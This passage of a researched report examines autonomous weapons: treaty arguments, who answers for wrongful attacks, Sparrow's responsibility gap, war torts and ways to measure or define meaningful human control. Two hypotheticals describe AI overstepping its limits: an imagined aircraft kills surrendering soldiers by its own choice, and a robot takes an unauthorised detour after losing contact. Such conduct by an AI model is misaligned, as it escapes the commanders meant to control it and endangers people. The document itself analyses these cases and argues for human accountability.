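Some delegations argued that existing humanitarian law is enough. It already applies to autonomous weapons, and its principles of distinction, proportionality and precautions don't depend on who or what selects the target. The attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia gives this argument some support, because condemning the attack doesn't require a ban on autonomous weapons.

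Another argument is that a state that accepts limits may lose to one that doesn't. The American targeting doctrine refers to rivals' progress in AI, and in his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. The strength of this argument depends on the weapon. A ship could lose its crew if it gave up automatic defence against missiles, but an army might lose much less by giving up weapons that select people without approval, because terminal guidance already helps its drones get past jamming.

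Verification is also difficult. An inspector can count missiles but may not be able to tell whether a gun such as the SGR-A1 needs approval to fire. A government could promise to keep humans in the loop, then change the software once a war began. Verification would be easier for weapons that have no means of receiving commands, such as the later V2Us.

Non-binding rules could also be agreed sooner than a treaty and include states that would reject one. They would give armies a common vocabulary and perhaps a common standard for testing, but states would have no legal obligation to follow them.

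### The case for a treaty

More than 100 states wanted new law, arguing that the existing rules weren't written for the problems autonomous weapons create. The ICRC stresses that what these weapons do is difficult to predict and limit. The person who activates one may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where. Existing law requires attackers to judge whether a target is lawful and to take precautions, but it was written for people who know what they are attacking. It doesn't state how much a commander must know before launching a weapon that selects its own targets. A treaty could address this by limiting what such a weapon may target and where and for how long it may operate.

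The UN human rights office doubts that machines can make the complex assessments the law requires, and is concerned about who would be accountable when they fail. It also warns that weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to get unless states prohibit them. Such groups wouldn't obey a treaty, but a ban could reduce the supply by stopping companies in participating states from making and selling the weapons. It would do little about drones that people assemble from ordinary parts.

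Supporters also consider the matter urgent. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to agree a treaty within a year. Brazil's delegate said armies were already using these weapons. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out that states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months and rejected what she described as an American proposal to spend five years agreeing on a mandate. Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said delay puts civilians at risk.

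The ICRC wants states to act on a UN General Assembly committee resolution from October 2026, in which 163 states called for negotiations on an instrument. That is more than the 100 or so that pressed for binding rules in Geneva, partly because at least 35 of the 163 aren't parties to the CCW. Some states may also support negotiating an instrument without wanting a binding one.

States that lose patience with the consensus rule could negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions. No single government could then veto the text, so a ban could be much stricter. But a government that disliked it could stay out. The United States, Russia and Ukraine never joined the cluster munitions treaty, and both armies in Ukraine have used the weapons. Without the main military powers, a treaty on autonomous weapons would bind many states that have no such weapons but few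 that are building them. It might still influence states outside it if their allies refused to host or buy the banned weapons.

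## Who answers for a wrongful attack at each level of control

After a wrongful attack, commanders can discipline the people involved, prosecutors can charge them with a war crime, and the state can pay the victims or their families. Automation makes it harder to discipline or convict anyone, because people make fewer of the decisions that lead to a particular death. It has much less effect on whether the state should pay.

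The table compares the levels of control. The records it lists exist only if the weapon carries the right equipment and the army keeps the data.

| Level | Who acts | What record it can leave | Who could face discipline or trial | Who could have to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | The operator aims and fires, usually on orders | The operator's video and commands, radio and chat messages | The operator and anyone who ordered the attack | The state |
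| Human in the loop | Software proposes a target and the operator approves it | The same, plus the software's proposal and how long the operator took | The operator, and a commander who left too little time for checking | The state, possibly the manufacturer |
| Human on the loop | Software attacks and the operator can stop it | Sensor data, software logs and any attempt to abort | The commander who activated the mode, and an operator who had time to stop the attack but didn't | The state, possibly the manufacturer |
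| Human out of the loop | Software attacks after a commander has launched the weapon | Launch orders and settings, plus whatever investigators recover from the wreck | The commander or programmer, if they intended the harm or recklessly risked it | The state, possibly the manufacturer |

The military may punish nobody for a wrongful attack even when investigators know exactly who took part. This happened after the Kabul strike, though the Uruzgan attack did lead to punishments.

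Automation can improve the record of an attack, since software can log what it detected and when, while people forget or lie. But a log entry such as "truck, 0.8" shows only what the software concluded. It doesn't show whether anyone should have foreseen the mistake. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof warns in *War Torts* (2016) that reading the code may not help either, because teams write programs with millions of lines of code and no member knows all of it.

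A victim who sues a manufacturer doesn't have to prove criminal intent, as the legal blog Rethinking SLIC points out, but there are other obstacles. American courts, for example, generally protect a contractor that built equipment to the government's specifications and disclosed the dangers it knew about.

### Intent, command and the state

A war crime is a serious violation of the law of war for which a court can punish an individual. According to Crootof, the accused must have acted wilfully, which usually means intentionally or recklessly. The International Committee of the Red Cross describes a reckless person as one who isn't certain that a result will happen but accepts that it may. Ordinary carelessness isn't enough for a conviction, although an army can discipline people for it.

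The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires "intent and knowledge" for a conviction. Under its wording, people intend a result if they mean to cause it or know that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. Someone who knowingly took a small risk may therefore escape conviction.

These rules work well enough when someone misuses an autonomous weapon. A court could convict a programmer who designed one to kill civilians, or a commander who recklessly sent one into a city when it couldn't tell soldiers from civilians. The strike on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia poses no special difficulty either, because people reportedly chose the target. Prosecutors would have to prove who chose it and what they knew about it, as they would with a piloted drone.

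It is difficult to hold anyone responsible when a commander uses a well-tested weapon in a suitable place and it attacks the wrong people for a reason nobody foresaw. A prosecutor would still have to prove intent, knowledge or recklessness. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that this is especially hard if the software learns, misreads its sensors or malfunctions. Crootof argues that a court neither can nor should convict anyone in such a case.

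When a weapon's error rate is known, it is harder to separate accidents from harm the commander knew would happen. Suppose tests show that a weapon picks a wrong target once in 1,000 attacks. A commander who launches 10,000 attacks can be practically certain of several mistakes, even though there is little reason to expect one in any single attack. Artillery officers also know that some of their shells will stray, and the law doesn't treat them as criminals if they take feasible precautions and the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. A low error rate may be acceptable on the same grounds. But if a commander knew that half of a weapon's attacks would hit civilian trucks, it would be hard to treat another such strike as an accident.

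Command responsibility makes superiors liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Justice in Conflict traces the modern doctrine to the 1945 trial of Tomoyuki Yamashita, a Japanese general whose troops committed atrocities in the Philippines. A superior is liable only if they had effective control over the subordinates, knew or had reason to know about the crimes, and failed to prevent or punish them.

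The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch (2015) argues that a robot can't have the state of mind that a crime requires, so there is no crime for the commander to prevent or punish. Crootof adds that nobody can punish a machine, and that a commander may be unable to stop an attack that ends before a person can react.

It is also unclear what would count as a warning to a commander. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry. One robot's mistake might put commanders on notice about that robot alone, or about every robot with the same software. The broader reading makes more sense because robots with the same software share its flaws, whereas one soldier's crime is weak evidence that another soldier will commit one. A commander who ignored such a warning and launched the weapon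 again might be directly guilty of recklessness, in which case prosecutors would not need the doctrine of command responsibility.

State responsibility depends least on who made the decision. A state owes full reparation if an attack by its weapon violates the law of war, and Crootof thinks this should apply whether an autonomous weapon is compared to a rifle or to a soldier. Her example is the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. She writes that the ship's Aegis system mislabelled the airliner as a fighter, whereas SIPRI attributes the mistake to the officers. The difference matters a great deal in deciding whether to blame the crew, but the United States agreed in 1996 to pay the victims' families $61.8 million without settling who or what had made the mistake.

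That agreement came eight years after the attack, and only after Iran had sued at the International Court of Justice. The United States never admitted fault. Civilians have no claim of their own under international law, so they depend on a government to take up their case or on the attacker's goodwill. A state also owes reparation only for unlawful acts. If a commander reasonably but wrongly believed that a target was military, the attack may have been lawful, and the state may owe the families nothing.

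### Sparrow's argument

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a "responsibility gap", which arises when a machine causes harm and no person can fairly be held responsible because no one controlled or could have foreseen the machine's behaviour. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow used this idea to argue against autonomous weapons.

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher, imagines an aircraft with a sophisticated artificial intelligence that bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft hasn't malfunctioned. It understands that they are surrendering and kills them for a reason, perhaps because guarding prisoners would cost too much. He then argues as follows:

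1. An army can fight a just war only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes. Otherwise it treats its enemies "like vermin", and grieving relatives can't find out who killed them and why.
2. The programmers aren't responsible unless they were negligent. They may have warned the army that the machine could attack the wrong targets. More importantly, a machine that learns and chooses for itself can do things they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.
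3. The commander isn't responsible. Orders influence such a machine but don't determine what it does, so a court would be punishing the commander for a choice that the machine made.
4. The machine isn't responsible. People can hold an agent responsible only if they can imagine punishing it, and punishment requires real suffering. An army could dismantle the aircraft, but that wouldn't satisfy a victim's family.
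5. Nobody is left to bear responsibility, so it is wrong to use such a weapon.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection and considers Sparrow's paper its fullest statement.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions in battle but don't fully understand the moral significance of what they do. The adults who send them don't control them, and the children can't fairly be blamed. He expects the weapons to remain in the same position for the foreseeable future, too independent for their commanders to be responsible and with too little moral understanding to be responsible themselves.

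The third step is the weakest when applied to existing weapons. Sparrow accepts that a commander can be responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, as for artillery that may miss. The V2U and the Molniya are much closer to this description than to his imagined aircraft. Their software matches patterns in a picture, and if it mistakes a civilian truck for a military one, that is an error of recognition rather than a moral choice.

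The first step can also be challenged, because people already die in war through accidents that are nobody's fault. Sparrow accepts this, but he objects to weapons whose nature typically makes it impossible to hold anyone responsible. His objection is therefore much weaker against a weapon that rarely does anything its commander didn't expect.

### Blaming the launch, sharing the blame and making states pay

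The most direct reply is that whoever launches an unpredictable weapon is responsible for launching it. Sparrow objects that this treats a smart weapon like an inaccurate gun, and that holding the launcher responsible becomes less fair as the machine makes more of the decisions. But people can be responsible for releasing something they know they can't control. Sparrow's own example of child soldiers supports this. International law makes it a war crime to use children under 15 to fight, whatever they do in battle, so the adults are responsible for sending them.

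The same approach would judge a commander on what they knew at launch about the weapon, the place and the people there. Greater unpredictability would make the launch harder to justify, so it wouldn't excuse the commander. This closes the responsibility gap when the launch was reckless, but not when a careful commander had good reason to trust the weapon. Punishing that commander would be as unfair as Sparrow fears.

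Responsibility can also be shared. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke argues that the military chain of command solves Sparrow's problem. Suppose a drone attacks an ambulance in fresh snow. The manufacturer never tested it in snow, a procurement officer accepted the incomplete tests, and a commander ignored a warning in the manual. Each can answer for their own failure, even though none of them chose the ambulance as a target.

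Sharing responsibility works less well if no one person's failure was serious, which was roughly the inspector general's view of the Kabul strike. An army can reduce this problem by deciding in advance who must check what, so that investigators can establish who failed to make a check.

Crootof proposes making states pay for wrongful harm caused by autonomous weapons, without proof that anyone was at fault. She calls these wrongs "war torts", after tort law, under which people can claim compensation for harm without a criminal conviction. Many legal systems hold the owner of a dangerous animal liable for the injuries it causes, however careful the owner was. Crootof argues that autonomous weapons are similarly dangerous even when used carefully. If states had to pay only for negligence, they could follow approved procedures and leave victims to bear the remaining losses. Strict liability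 would give states a reason to consider both how carefully they use such weapons and how often. It would require new law, which states would have to agree to.

Crootof thinks states might accept strict liability, because governments often object to moral blame more than to payment. The United States offered money to the Flight 655 families soon after the attack, while rejecting Iran's description of it as a crime. Between 2001 and early 2007, it also paid about $32 million to civilians it injured in Afghanistan and Iraq and to the families of those it killed there. But those payments were voluntary, and a state that chooses when to pay may not want a binding duty. Rich states might also come to treat compensation as a running cost. Strict liability would help victims, but it wouldn't establish that anyone had done wrong, which is part of what Sparrow thinks their families deserve.

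In a second article with the same title, Crootof (2022) extended the proposal to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks. Under this version, the Ahmadi family in Kabul would have had a right to compensation even though the Pentagon found no violation of the law.

### Operators who take the blame

Sparrow worries that nobody will be responsible, while Madeleine Elish, an American anthropologist who studies automation, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. The operator was the last person to touch the system but had little control over the outcome.

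Crootof retells one of Elish's cases, in which an airliner stalled and the pilot could have recovered fairly easily. The stall alarm fell silent when the stall exceeded the alarm's limits. Each time the pilot did the right thing, the alarm sounded again, so he seemed to be making matters worse. Anyone who looked only at the controls would blame the pilot.

If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shoot-down in 2003 is right, the Army board that wanted to reprimand the officer was blaming him for an order that the Patriot system's design had made dangerous. A person who approves a weapon's targets could easily end up in the same position. If an overloaded operator approves the wrong target, the log will record the approval but may not record who decided that one operator was enough.

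Badly designed rules can encourage armies and companies to put such people in place. Wilson and colleagues describe a proposed EU law on AI liability, since withdrawn, that excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim that they kept a human in the loop. Crootof's 2016 proposal could have a similar effect, because if states were strictly liable only for autonomous weapons, an army could avoid paying by adding an operator who approved everything. Her 2022 version largely removes that incentive, because the state would pay regardless of who or what chose the target.

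Elish's point doesn't apply to every operator. An operator with a clear picture of the situation, enough time and the authority to refuse is to blame for approving an obviously unlawful attack, even if software recommended it. Investigators need to find out whether the operator could have prevented the mistake or was only there to approve the attack.

### Measuring the operator's influence

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to measure how much an operator affects what happens. Their score is the share of uncertainty about the outcome that remains once one knows everything the automation detected, concluded and chose:

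*responsibility = H(outcome | automation) / H(outcome)*

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an attack happens with probability *p*, then

*H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)*

This equals 1 bit if attacking and holding fire are equally likely, and 0 if one of them is certain. An observer who knew what the automation did could always predict the outcome if the score were 0, but that knowledge wouldn't help at all if the score were 1.

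Suppose a machine recommends an attack half the time, and the operator reverses its recommendation at random in 10 per cent of cases. Sometimes the operator cancels an attack and sometimes orders one that the machine advised against. Attacks still happen half the time, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit. An observer who knows the recommendation can predict the outcome 90 per cent of the time, and the remaining uncertainty is

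*−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits*

The score is therefore 0.47. If the operator reverses only 1 per cent of recommendations, it is 0.08. The example is this report's own, calculated with Douer and Meyer's formula for a weapon whose operator can overrule it in both directions. An operator who could only cancel attacks would score about 0.24 if they cancelled 10 per cent of those recommended at random, and about 0.04 if they cancelled 1 per cent.

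| What the operator does with the machine's recommendations | Score |
|---|---|
| Always follows them | 0 |
| Reverses 1% at random | 0.08 |
| Reverses 10% at random | 0.47 |
| Ignores them and tosses a coin | 1 |
| Always does the opposite | 0 |

Random overrides shouldn't count as meaningful control. The formula attributes to the operator all the uncertainty that the automation doesn't explain, whether it comes from careful judgement, a coin toss or a slip. An operator who always does the opposite of what the machine recommends scores zero, despite changing every outcome. An operator who checks each target thoroughly also scores zero if they always agree because the machine is always right. An army could raise its operators' scores by encouraging random overrides.

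Douer and Meyer avoid some of this in their calculations by assuming that the operator is rational and has separate information, such as a camera picture when the machine relies on radar. In their main example, one object in five is a real target. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, the operator's share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent. If the two are equally good, the share is between 40 and 60 per cent when both are very accurate and between 60 and 80 per cent when both are poor. So a human in the loop can have very little responsibility for the outcome if the machine is much better at the task.

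The model can also give the same score to an operator in the loop and one on the loop, because it leaves out time and assumes that the operator can always step in. The difference matters a great deal when there are five seconds to stop a missile launch, because the weapon fires if an operator on the loop does nothing.

People seem to notice how much influence they have. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), participants felt more responsible when the model predicted a larger role for them. Their actual influence on the outcome explained about half of this effect.

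The score is most useful to someone designing a system or deciding whether an operator's job is worth having. A very low score before deployment suggests that the operator may become a crumple zone. The score is much less useful at a trial, because it averages over many decisions. An operator who followed the machine 999 times and then overruled it to attack a school is fully responsible for that attack. A low score is not an excuse either, since an operator can get one by approving everything without looking.

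### Meaningful human control and meaningful human command

The demand for "meaningful human control" is meant to ensure that people keep enough understanding of a weapon, and enough influence over it, to be responsible for its effects. States and researchers have never agreed on a definition. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, list four common elements:

- operators have the training and information to make sound decisions;
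- they can intervene effectively and have time to do so;
- the weapon is predictable and reliable after extensive testing;
- a system of accountability covers the weapon from design to retirement.

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven made the idea more precise in 2018 with two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking requires the whole system, people and machines together, to respond to the relevant moral reasons of its designers and users and to the relevant facts around it. For example, if surrender is a reason to hold fire, the system must be able to hold fire when a soldier surrenders. Tracing requires at least one person who designs or operates the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

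These conditions don't require a person to approve every attack. A ship's gun that fires automatically at incoming missiles could meet both if it responds to the features that make a missile dangerous and its commander understands its limits. An FPV drone that has locked onto a dugout and lost its link fails the tracking condition if the people inside surrender, even though everyone knows which pilot chose the target. A poorly trained operator who approves targets by reflex fails the tracing condition, because approving an attack isn't the same as understanding it. Random overrides fail the tracking condition because they don't respond to any reason for or against an attack.

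Even if both conditions were met, a court might not be able to convict anyone. Crootof points out that a well-tested weapon may still attack the wrong people, even when its operator is well informed. Investigators would then know who was in control, but that person wouldn't have acted wilfully. Meaningful control makes such cases rarer and gives victims someone who can explain the decision.

Hepworth and colleagues want armies to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They argue that supervising a robot closely loses much of the benefit of its autonomy. They base their proposal on mission command, in which officers tell subordinates what to achieve and why but let them decide how. A commander would set a robot's goal, limits and acceptable risks, and the robot would act on its own within them. They argue that there is no accountability gap because a chain of human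 decisions always leads to a weapon's deployment.

In a fictional example, a ground robot evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the robot to report any detour that would add more than 5 per cent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round it would add 7 per cent. The robot's request for instructions doesn't get through, so it takes the detour without permission. The commander approves it afterwards.

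Most people would want a robot that had lost contact to exceed its limits if that helped a casualty. A weapon that did the same would be much more dangerous, and approving an unlawful attack afterwards wouldn't help the people it had killed. The American directive on autonomous weapons would require the weapon to break off the attack.

People can usually trace the decisions that led to a weapon's use, but this doesn't establish that any of those decisions was wrong. Meaningful human command places accountability with the military unit, through its controls and established practices. An army can retrain or reorganise a unit, but a criminal court tries individuals. For meaningful human command to be useful in a prosecution, orders would have to record who set the weapon's limits, what that person knew about its faults, and who was responsible for withdrawing it if it exceeded those limits.
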